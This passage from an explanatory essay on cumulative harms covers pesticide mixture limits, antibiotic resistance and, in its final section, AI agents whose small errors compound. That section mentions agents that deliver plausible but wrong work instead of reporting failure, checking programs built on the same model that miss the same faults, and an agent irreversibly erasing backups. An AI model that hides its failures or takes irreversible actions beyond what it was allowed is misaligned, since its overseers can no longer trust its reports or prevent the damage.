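Enzyme tests in rats may also miss harm to children's developing brains. The EPA considered a 10 per cent reduction in enzyme activity protective because it knew of no behavioural effects in animals below that level. But *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports David Bellinger's estimate that American children aged five and under had lost a total of more than 16 million IQ points to organophosphates. Averaged over 25.5 million children, that is about 0.6 points each. His estimate for lead was 22.9 million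 points.

The figure for organophosphates is uncertain because it applies the results of existing studies to the whole country and does not account for interactions between different causes. If it is roughly right, the EPA either set the limit on combined exposure too high or measured the wrong effect. The environmental law group Earthjustice has since petitioned the agency to cancel food uses of organophosphates that the agency found unsafe in its own assessments.

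### The dispute over a European mixture factor

The EPA could calculate the organophosphate total because it regulates each of those pesticides and has detailed data on how they act. Regulators know much less about most industrial chemicals. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, mostly assesses them one at a time. It does not deal systematically with *coincidental mixtures*, which form when chemicals from different products mix in a river or a person's body.

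A *mixture assessment factor* would account for these mixtures without regulators having to identify them. Regulators would divide the acceptable exposure to each chemical by the same number. With a factor of 5, each of the five pesticides in the earlier example could reach only 20 per cent of its original limit, so their combined hazard index would be at most 1. A sixth chemical at its new maximum could raise the index to 1.2. The factor is therefore a stricter per-decision bound, and it limits the total only if few chemicals approach their maximum at the same time.

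Supporters of a mixture assessment factor argue that the present system ignores chemical combinations that everyone encounters. Rudén (2025), in *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor (MAF) in REACH*, made this case to the European Commission on behalf of 250 scientists. The factor would also protect people from combinations that nobody has studied, which are far too numerous to test one by one.

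The right factor is unclear. According to the Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Addressing Chemical Mixtures*, case studies of real mixtures suggest values from 4 to 500. A factor of 500 would limit each chemical to 0.2 per cent of its current acceptable exposure. Until better data are available, Rudén recommends a factor of 5 for chemicals produced in large volumes.

In *Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025), Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, opposes a "blanket" factor. Opponents argue that a few chemicals usually account for most of a mixture's risk, so regulators should find those and restrict them directly. Suppose a river contains 20 chemicals, two at 60 per cent of their limits and 18 at 1 per cent. The hazard index is 1.38, and the two main chemicals account for 87 per cent of it. Cutting those two to 40 per cent of their limits would lower the index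 to 0.98.

A factor of 5 would force the same two chemicals down to 20 per cent and reduce the index to 0.58, a larger reduction than necessary. But it would require no cut in the other 18, because they are already far below their new limits. If a few chemicals do account for most of the risk, a general factor would therefore burden fewer companies than "blanket" suggests. The stronger objection is that it would also restrict a chemical at 60 per cent of its limit where people encounter nothing else that acts the same way.

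The organophosphate assessment supports the claim that a few uses can account for most of a total. But the EPA had to collect data on the whole group to identify them, and a general factor is meant for cases where nobody has done that work. Opponents are also right that combined effects larger than simple addition predicts appear to be uncommon. This is an argument against a very large factor, but five chemicals, each at 30 per cent of its limit, add up to 150 per cent of a safe total even without such effects.

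*Include a mixture allocation factor to improve EU chemical risk management* (2025), a policy paper in *Science*, proposes an approach closer to the American one. Lorusso (2026) explains in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that regulators would divide an acceptable total risk among chemicals according to how much each contributes, instead of applying one number to every chemical. That would avoid needless cuts, but regulators would need more data and would have to decide which companies should cut back. PARC, an EU research partnership on chemical risks, notes that the details of how a factor would work remain underdeveloped.

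The Commission promised in 2020 to consider a mixture factor as part of a wider revision of REACH. Its internal quality-control board rejected a first draft of the revision in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that the Commission would not proceed, saying that companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

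The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes through comitology, which does not require new legislation. In June, the Council of the EU's background paper for environment ministers, *REACH Regulation* (2026), suggested several such changes, but not a mixture factor. In August the Commission's environment department publicised the *Science* proposal in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026). Lorusso reported that, as of September, EU law did not require a mixture factor and it was unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue.

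## Antibiotic resistance and useful decisions that add to a shared harm

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from growing, and a course can save the life of the person who takes it, whereas a pesticide residue doesn't benefit the child who eats it. Each course also favours any bacteria that can survive the drug, and these can spread to other people. If enough of them spread, the drug stops working even for patients who have never taken it. Unlike lead and CFCs, resistant bacteria multiply, so the harm can keep growing long after the prescription that started it.

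### What one course does to other people

A person's gut holds a vast number of bacteria, most of them harmless. A few may already resist a particular antibiotic because of a chance mutation or a gene they picked up from another bacterium. An antibiotic taken for a chest infection often also reaches the gut and kills bacteria that did not cause the infection.

Suppose a patient carries a billion *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and 1,000 of them are resistant. If an antibiotic kills all but one in a million of the others, about 1,000 susceptible bacteria survive alongside the 1,000 resistant ones. The resistant share rises from one in a million to one half, and the survivors then multiply and refill the gut.

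The patient recovers and notices nothing. The resistant bacteria spread to other people on hands, in food and water, and on hospital equipment. Someone who never took the drug may carry them for months before a few reach the bladder or the blood and a doctor finds that the usual treatment fails. Bacteria also pass copies of resistance genes to one another, often on plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A harmless bacterium can therefore make a dangerous one resistant.

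It is unclear how long the change lasts in one person. *Trimethoprim prescription and subsequent resistance in childhood urinary infection* (2014) examined children's urine samples for *E. coli* resistant to trimethoprim, a common drug for urinary infections. The odds of finding resistant bacteria were 4.7 times as high 15 to 28 days after a prescription as in children who had never had one, and 3.2 times as high after 29 to 84 days. If a quarter of samples from untreated children contained resistant bacteria, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 61 per cent of samples did. After 84 days the difference was no longer statistically significant.

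Resistance may last longer after taking other drugs. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, describes an experiment in which 60 volunteers took ciprofloxacin, a quinolone antibiotic, for five days. In most of those whose gut bacteria became resistant, the resistance had not receded 70 days later.

### Why a limit on each prescription is hard to write

A per-decision bound would have to limit the harm that one course of antibiotics may do to other people. That harm is about the same whether the patient has pneumonia or a cold, because the drug kills gut bacteria either way. A bound strict enough to prevent a useless course for a cold would therefore also prevent a lifesaving course for pneumonia.

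Doctors ask whether a patient needs an antibiotic. This rules out antibiotics for colds, which are caused by viruses, but it doesn't limit total use, because any number of patients can have bacterial infections that need treatment.

Suppose a course of antibiotics lowers a very ill patient's risk of death by 1 in 100, and the resistance it spreads causes an average of one death elsewhere for every 10,000 courses. Even a doctor who cared equally about strangers would prescribe it, because a million such courses would save 10,000 people and kill 100. But if the same drug lowers the risk by only 1 in 100,000 for patients with mild infections, a million courses would save 10 people and kill 100. A doctor who considers only the patient would prescribe in both cases, because each patient still gains a little.

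The benefit also shrinks as resistance spreads. Once half of all infections resist the drug, a course that used to save 1 in 100 very ill patients saves 1 in 200. Much of the harm falls on later patients, while early patients received the full benefit.

No one can reliably estimate the harm when the doctor writes the prescription, either. A resistant strain at first spreads at a rate proportional to its size, like the invasive plant in the earlier formula, and slows down only when few susceptible bacteria remain for it to replace. Suppose 1 in 1,000 bacteria in a population is resistant and the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria doubles every year. After five years, only 3 per cent are resistant and few doctors would have noticed a problem, but after ten years about half are resistant.

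### Counting the deaths

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), known as the GRAM study, gives the fullest estimate of the damage. In 2021, resistance was *associated* with an estimated 4.71 million deaths, of which 1.14 million were *attributable* to it.

Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the people with resistant infections had had no infection. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the usual drugs had worked against the same infections. If 30 of 100 patients with a resistant infection die, and 20 would have died of a treatable one, then 30 deaths are associated with resistance and 10 are attributable to it. The attributable figure is the better measure of the effect of resistance itself, while the associated figure shows how many deaths a vaccine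 or clean water could avert by preventing the infections.

Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance in 2050, and a total of 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050. Most of the rise in deaths comes from a larger and older population. After adjusting for age, they expect the death rate to fall slightly, from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

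Annual deaths associated with antibiotic resistance rose by only 163,000 between 1990 and 2019, to 4.94 million, because large changes offset each other. Population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million deaths a year, and the growing share of resistant bacteria added another 675,000. Lower death rates from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, reduced the total by 3.1 million. The small net rise seems to support the view that societies can adapt to slow harm, but an official who watched only the number of deaths would have missed that the drugs were becoming less effective.

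All of these figures depend heavily on modelling. Naghavi and colleagues produced estimates for 204 countries and territories, but their detailed records linking causes of death to sepsis came from only 23.

The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks resistance as well as deaths. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. In 2023 one in six infections was resistant to treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a summary from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. In South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, it was one in three. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for more than 40 per cent of the antibiotics monitored, on average by 5 to 15 per cent a year. If resistance rose by 10 per cent a year, a drug that failed against 10 per cent of infections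 in 2018 would have failed against 16 per cent in 2023.

Nearly half of countries reported no data for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. Laboratories that test few patients may mostly test those whose first treatment has already failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is.

### Finland and Kronoberg

Chlorine in the stratosphere declines slowly once emissions stop. Two attempts to reverse antibiotic resistance, one in Finland and one in Sweden, show that resistance may or may not decline when antibiotic use falls.

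During the 1980s, Finnish doctors tripled their use of erythromycin, a macrolide antibiotic they prescribed for throat and skin infections. According to *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*, the share of group A streptococci (the bacteria that cause strep throat) resistant to erythromycin rose from 5 per cent in 1988 to 13 per cent in 1990. National guidelines in 1991 recommended that doctors prescribe fewer macrolides.

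Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, tracked resistance in 39,247 samples from throats and wounds. Macrolide use fell in a single year from 2.40 to 1.38 daily doses per 1,000 people, or from about 12,000 people taking the drugs on any given day to about 7,000 in a country of five million. Resistance then fell from 16.5 per cent in 1992 to 8.6 per cent in 1996. The whole country changed its prescribing at once, so there was no comparison group, and a shift in the circulating strains may have contributed to the fall in resistance.

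In a stricter test, doctors in the Swedish county of Kronoberg cut their use of trimethoprim by 85 per cent from October 2004 to September 2006, while a neighbouring county carried on as before. Resistance in *E. coli* barely changed, and accounts differ on the direction. Pennings reports a slight fall, and *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise. Strama's *Ingen hejdad resistensutveckling mot antibiotika trots minskad förbrukning av läkemedel* (2007), a statement from the Swedish expert network on antibiotics, said that the cut had no effect that was useful for treating patients. It warned that nobody can count on resistance reversing quickly, even after a drastic reduction in use.

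### Why some resistance stays

Resistance often puts a bacterium at a slight disadvantage when the drug is absent, which biologists call a fitness cost. A resistant bacterium may grow more slowly, for example, because it uses energy to make a protein it needs only when the drug is present. The fitness cost determines how quickly the population becomes susceptible again once the drug is gone, because susceptible bacteria outgrow resistant ones only if resistance has such a cost.

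Small differences in how much resistance disadvantages bacteria in the absence of a drug have large effects on how long it persists. Suppose half of the bacteria are resistant when doctors stop using the drug. If the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria then falls by 50 per cent a year, the resistant share takes just over three years to reach 10 per cent. If the ratio falls by 5 per cent a year, it takes 43 years, and if resistance is no disadvantage, the share never falls.

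In Finland the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria fell by about 17 per cent a year. In Kronoberg, researchers detected no disadvantage to bacteria from trimethoprim resistance, according to One Health Trust (2010). A modest disadvantage would have been hard to detect in two years. If the ratio had fallen by 5 per cent a year, a resistant share of 30 per cent would have dropped only to 28 per cent.

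Resistance genes also spread together. In *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) found that 78 per cent of 320 trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* samples from Kronoberg also resisted ampicillin, a form of penicillin. When a patient takes ampicillin, bacteria with both kinds of resistance survive, so trimethoprim resistance spreads without anyone taking trimethoprim. Kronoberg's doctors had replaced trimethoprim with other antibiotics instead of treating fewer patients. A thesis on the trial, *Antibiotic Resistance and Population Dynamics of Escherichia coli*, concluded that scientists had probably relied too much on fitness costs and given too little weight to linked resistance.

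Finland's experience with trimethoprim supports this explanation. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* reports that resistance among *E. coli* from urinary infections there rose from about 10 to 40 per cent between 1978 and 1984. It kept rising after doctors withdrew the drug, because the resistance gene was on a piece of DNA that could move between plasmids and into the chromosome. The difference between the two famous cases therefore probably has more to do with the drug and the bacterium than with Finnish and Swedish doctors.

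In Britain, prescriptions of sulfonamides, a class of antibacterial drugs, fell by about 97 per cent between 1991 and 1999. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* reports that the share of *E. coli* from London resistant to them rose from 39.2 to 45.8 per cent over the same period. For a patient who needs the drug, this resistance is irreversible in practice, even if the bacteria eventually become susceptible again.

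Other cases are much more encouraging. Pennings found that resistance to quinolones in *E. coli* fell in 15 of the 16 European countries that reduced their use between 2011 and 2021. Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic given to farm animals, in 1995, when about three quarters of samples of one gut bacterium from chickens were resistant to it. The share fell to 40 per cent a year later and eventually settled below 5 per cent. However, Pennings set out to collect successes, and notes that researchers may never publish failures. Bacteria can also acquire further mutations that remove the disadvantage of being resistant, so a drug that would regain its effectiveness after a short period of heavy use may not do so after a long one.

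### Limits on total use

A national target for antibiotic use limits total use, and Finland's guidelines worked much like such a limit for a single class of drugs. The review of sulfonamides and trimethoprim suggests that resistance appears once a population uses more than roughly 15 to 25 daily doses per 1,000 people, and that prescribing must fall by at least half to reverse it. The Kronoberg trial cut prescribing by well over half without reversing resistance, so a cut of that size is not always enough.

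A target for reducing the use of one drug can also fail because doctors switch to another that selects for the same bacteria. A target for total antibiotic use avoids that problem, but it counts a dose of an old penicillin the same as a dose of a last-resort drug, so doctors could meet it by prescribing less penicillin and more of the last-resort drug.

Reserve lists deal with that weakness. WHO sorts antibiotics into Access, Watch and Reserve groups. UKHSA's *Antimicrobial resistance in E. coli bacteriuria* explains that Watch drugs have a higher potential to cause resistance and suit a limited number of conditions, while doctors keep Reserve drugs for life-threatening infections that resist several other antibiotics. A doctor can follow these groupings without estimating the harm of one course, because the list already accounts for it.

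But a list protects its drugs only while the alternatives work. More than 55 per cent of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of bloodstream infections, now resist third-generation cephalosporins, the first-choice treatment. When those drugs fail, doctors have good reason to use carbapenems, a stronger class, but heavier use selects for resistance to them. Deaths attributable to carbapenem resistance rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021, according to Naghavi and colleagues.

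Stewardship programmes try to cut prescriptions that do patients little good, through guidelines, advice and checks on prescribing. The American health system for veterans reduced its use of quinolones by more than 80 per cent between 2007 and 2022, and resistance to them fell in most of the bacteria surveyed. *Changes in resistance among coliform bacteraemia* notes that evidence is weaker outside hospitals, where doctors write most prescriptions.

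All of these measures require monitoring. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have a national plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries have both funded and fully carried out theirs. Just over half have systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. One proposed target is to reduce deaths attributable to resistance to 10 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030, or about 1.08 million, compared with a forecast of 1.28 million for that year.

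### New drugs and fewer infections

Medicine has survived the loss of individual antibiotics because doctors had others to use. That reserve is a means of correction, and each lost drug makes the next loss more dangerous. New drugs can rebuild the reserve. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

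That estimate assumes that the new drugs gradually halve deaths from resistance in these bacteria by 2036, which may be optimistic. Most drugs in the later stages of development are variants of existing ones, and resistance often appears before a new antibiotic goes on sale. Holding a new drug in reserve would keep it effective for longer, but companies would sell very little of it and so have little reason to develop one.

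Preventing infections reduces the total without withholding treatment from anyone. Among children under five, deaths attributable to resistance in *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, fell from 158,000 in 1990 to 35,100 in 2021. Naghavi and colleagues connect the wider fall in young children's deaths to vaccination, clean water and sanitation. A child who never catches pneumonia needs no antibiotic for it, so each prevented infection also removes a chance for resistance to spread.

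### Where people get too few antibiotics

A strict limit on antibiotic use could kill people in countries where many patients already go without the drugs. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest death rate attributable to resistance in 2021, at 18.5 per 100,000 people compared with 11.4 in rich countries. PAHO notes that last-resort drugs are often unavailable in poorer countries. Many children still die because they cannot get any adequate antibiotic.

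The forecasts strongly support this objection. If countries with weaker health systems brought their treatment of infections up to a high standard by 2030, and people could get the right antibiotics, about 92 million deaths would be avoided by 2050. That is more than twice the 39.1 million deaths that resistance is expected to cause. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one includes deaths from infections that ordinary drugs can treat and reflects better hospital care as well as better access to medicine. The method also does not appear to account for the extra resistance that wider antibiotic use would cause. Still, a policy that slowed resistance by denying treatment in poor countries could easily do more harm than good.

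How a limit is shared therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose two countries with equal populations use 25 and 5 daily doses per 1,000 people, and want to cut the combined 30 to 24. Equal percentage cuts would leave them with 20 and 4, and the second country would lose drugs it needs. If the second were instead allowed to rise to 8, the first would have to fall to 16, a cut of 36 per cent. Finland cut its use of macrolides by slightly more than that in a year, though cutting all antibiotics by as much would be harder.

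More treatment can even reduce resistance. In the early 1990s, nearly 20 per cent of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to several drugs, partly because some patients had stopped treatment early, leaving resistant bacteria alive. The city sent health workers to watch patients take their medicine every day. This programme grew from fewer than 50 patients in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. The city also improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and its main jail. Both the number of cases and the share that were resistant fell.

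Poor access and needless use often occur in the same place, because a doctor without a laboratory has to guess. Some patients get an antibiotic for a virus, and others get one that their bacteria resist. Better testing would reduce both errors, but only 36 per cent of countries have a national reference laboratory that can test for all the resistant bacteria and fungi WHO monitors. The target for 2030 is 80 per cent.

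## AI systems whose small errors compound

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task without waiting for a person to approve each step. It might read a customer's complaint, find the order, work out a refund and pay it. Each step relies on the earlier ones, so an agent that picks the wrong order may later pay the wrong refund. Most such mistakes are small and, if somebody notices them, much easier to reverse than antibiotic resistance.

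### One per cent per step

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step has a 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 steps without one. If a checking program catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of a faultless result rises to 90 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps an agent can complete with an overall chance of success s is

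H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it has the same chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to reach a much gloomier conclusion, with a slide that called such language models "doomed".

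The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the agent never corrects itself. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a misspelt street name counts the same as a deleted customer database.

### When mistakes come together

Companies often run many copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a particular mistake today. If the chances are independent, about 10 agents will make it, and the chance that more than 30 will is below one in a million. But if the mistake comes from a flaw in the model that a single event would trigger in every copy, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 agents make it and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The average is 10 in both cases, but a company that could absorb 30 mistakes in a day might not survive 1,000.

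In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this problem using the mathematics of bank regulation. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They show that adding agents doesn't reduce a risk that comes from a shared model. Using different models helps, but agents that defer to one another more under stress can still fail together.

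Shared flaws weaken error correction too. If two checking programs each catch nine mistakes in ten, independently, only one mistake in 100 gets past both, and the chance of 100 faultless steps rises from 90 to 99 per cent. If the second program is a copy of the first and misses the same mistakes, the chance stays at 90 per cent.

One mistake can also make the next more likely. Suppose an agent's risk is 1 per cent per step until its first mistake and 10 per cent afterwards. Over 100 steps, its chance of a faultless run is 37 per cent, the same as for an agent whose risk stays at 1 per cent, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But it makes about four mistakes on average, compared with one for the other agent. A test that only records whether each run was faultless would give both agents the same score.

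### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues found this effect in a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first total right. But even the best model in this test had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth total without a mistake.

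The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could correctly add up 2,176 numbers at least 80 per cent of the time, which by the simple formula means about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Newer models are even stronger, but there are many more ways to go wrong in real tasks than in addition.

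In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on work documents from 52 fields, including accounting and textile design. They asked a model to make a change and then, in a fresh session, to reverse it. In one case the model split a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merged the files again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content counted as damage. After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had damaged about 25 per cent of the content on average, compared with 50 per cent across all 19.

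Most of the damage came from a few bad rounds, although these averages look like the result of steady erosion. A model would return a document almost intact several times and then ruin 10 to 30 per cent of it in a single round. Failures of this size caused about 80 per cent of the total damage. One large failure should be easier to catch than a hundred small ones. But the best models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and a wrong figure in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing page.

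The simple formula fits these results poorly. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the original after the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same share with each pair, it would have scored 56 after ten, but it scored 71.5. Damage was still increasing after 100 edits, though more slowly.

Nobody checked the documents between edits, though a careful user might. Results also depended heavily on the type of document: 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code without loss. Models are also improving quickly. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7.

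By another measure, reliability has improved more slowly than this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and on customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and agents often failed a task they had solved on another attempt. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning made many of them fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

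The overall score includes how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Recent models did better on this measure, but on the research tasks they were no better than older models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and a few were worse. A user who relied on an agent to flag its own doubtful work would miss many mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of the score and report it separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still have a good average. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models had the fewest violations of any kind. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But the customer-service test had only 26 usable tasks, too few to measure mistakes as rare as one in 10,000.

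### What a time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

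METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon might really be 4 hours or 23.

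Even an exact 50 per cent horizon wouldn't show how often a model makes rare, unnoticed mistakes. By the simple formula, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 23 minutes 99 per cent of the time. Real models don't follow the formula closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate on much shorter tasks could therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

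METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because that would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Its January set had 228 tasks (METR 2026), and METR normally runs each one six times, which makes 1,368 runs. If a model succeeded in every run, and the runs were independent, METR could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 450. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

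METR scores its tasks automatically against clear criteria, so a mistake counts only if the criteria cover it. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole.

Obvious and hidden failures also count equally toward a horizon. For example, two agents might each fail half of their tasks. The first always stops with an error message when it fails, while the second delivers plausible but wrong work in a tenth of its failures. After 1,000 tasks, the second agent would have left 50 hidden mistakes and the first none, but both would have the same horizon.

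METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, which would mean that rare mistakes are becoming rarer on tasks of any given length. But people give better agents longer tasks, and more of them. If the rate of hidden mistakes per hour of work halves while the amount of work quadruples, the number of hidden mistakes doubles.

Agents' performance inside AI companies is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use agents. Without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80 per cent horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The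 exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to infer the METR figures from other test scores. Part of the gap is expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most real work isn't.

### Twice as much code and no more of it withdrawn

The best evidence that small errors need not build up comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they made to its code. Average monthly changes per developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written.

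The share of code changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if AI had filled the code with obvious faults. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality.

An engineer reverses a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding that undoing the change is easier than patching the fault. An undiscovered security hole therefore causes no reversal, and neither does code that works but is so confusing that every later change takes longer. If a fault is found a year later, other code may depend on the change that caused it, so engineers will probably patch the fault instead. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and the cost of maintaining the code.

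The number of bad changes can also grow while their share stays steady, just as total lead could grow under the limit on lead per gallon. The company's total changes grew 3.1-fold, so if the same share had hidden faults, the number of new hidden faults each month also grew 3.1-fold.

Meanwhile, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review replaced the missing human review, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent. This may work well, but an automated reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same faults, and people who seldom review code may get worse at it.

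Other evidence suggests that the decline in human review is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46 per cent of the early 2024 level. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

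### Training models on their own output

A model's errors can also affect later models. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier models.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. They called this decline *model collapse*. Rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model that mentions it at the same rate writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model has no way to learn it.

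In that experiment, each model's output replaced most or all of the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the human text and added each model's output to it. They calculated the effect for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If the first model has an error of E, replacing the data gives an error of nE after n generations. Adding to the data keeps the error below (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E, however many generations follow. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its random errors add only E/n² to the total, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. Their experiments with small models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

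The ceiling depends on training each model on all the data collected so far, which takes more and more computing power. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) instead trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection, and performance declined slowly. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in another simplified setting that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

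Checking the data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) prevented the decline by filtering out bad synthetic examples before training, even with an imperfect filter. Developers also filter their data and keep collecting human text, and their models have continued to improve. An archive of text from before AI writing became common makes errors easier to correct, because a developer who discovers a problem can retrain on the archived text.

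### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee prove that catching and repairing mistakes, the remedies so far, cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it the bank would lose. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. They then require the average harm in the very worst cases to stay below a fixed limit. If the harm is irreversible, only prevention can meet that requirement, no matter how much detection or undoing is added.

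Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions a day on a company's files, and each action has a one in ten million chance of erasing the only backup. The chance that it erases the backup within a year is about 84 per cent. A tool that could restore every other file would not lower that chance, and neither would a monitor that noticed the erasure within a second. The engineers who lost Viking 1 also found their mistake quickly, but too late to fix it. Taking away the agent's permission to erase backups would reduce the chance to zero.

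The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. That is true of a monthly audit, but not of a rule that a person must approve every deletion in advance. Such a rule is a form of prevention rather than review, so the result is partly a matter of definition. The result can still help a company decide where to put its reviewers, since only a check before an irreversible action can stop it.

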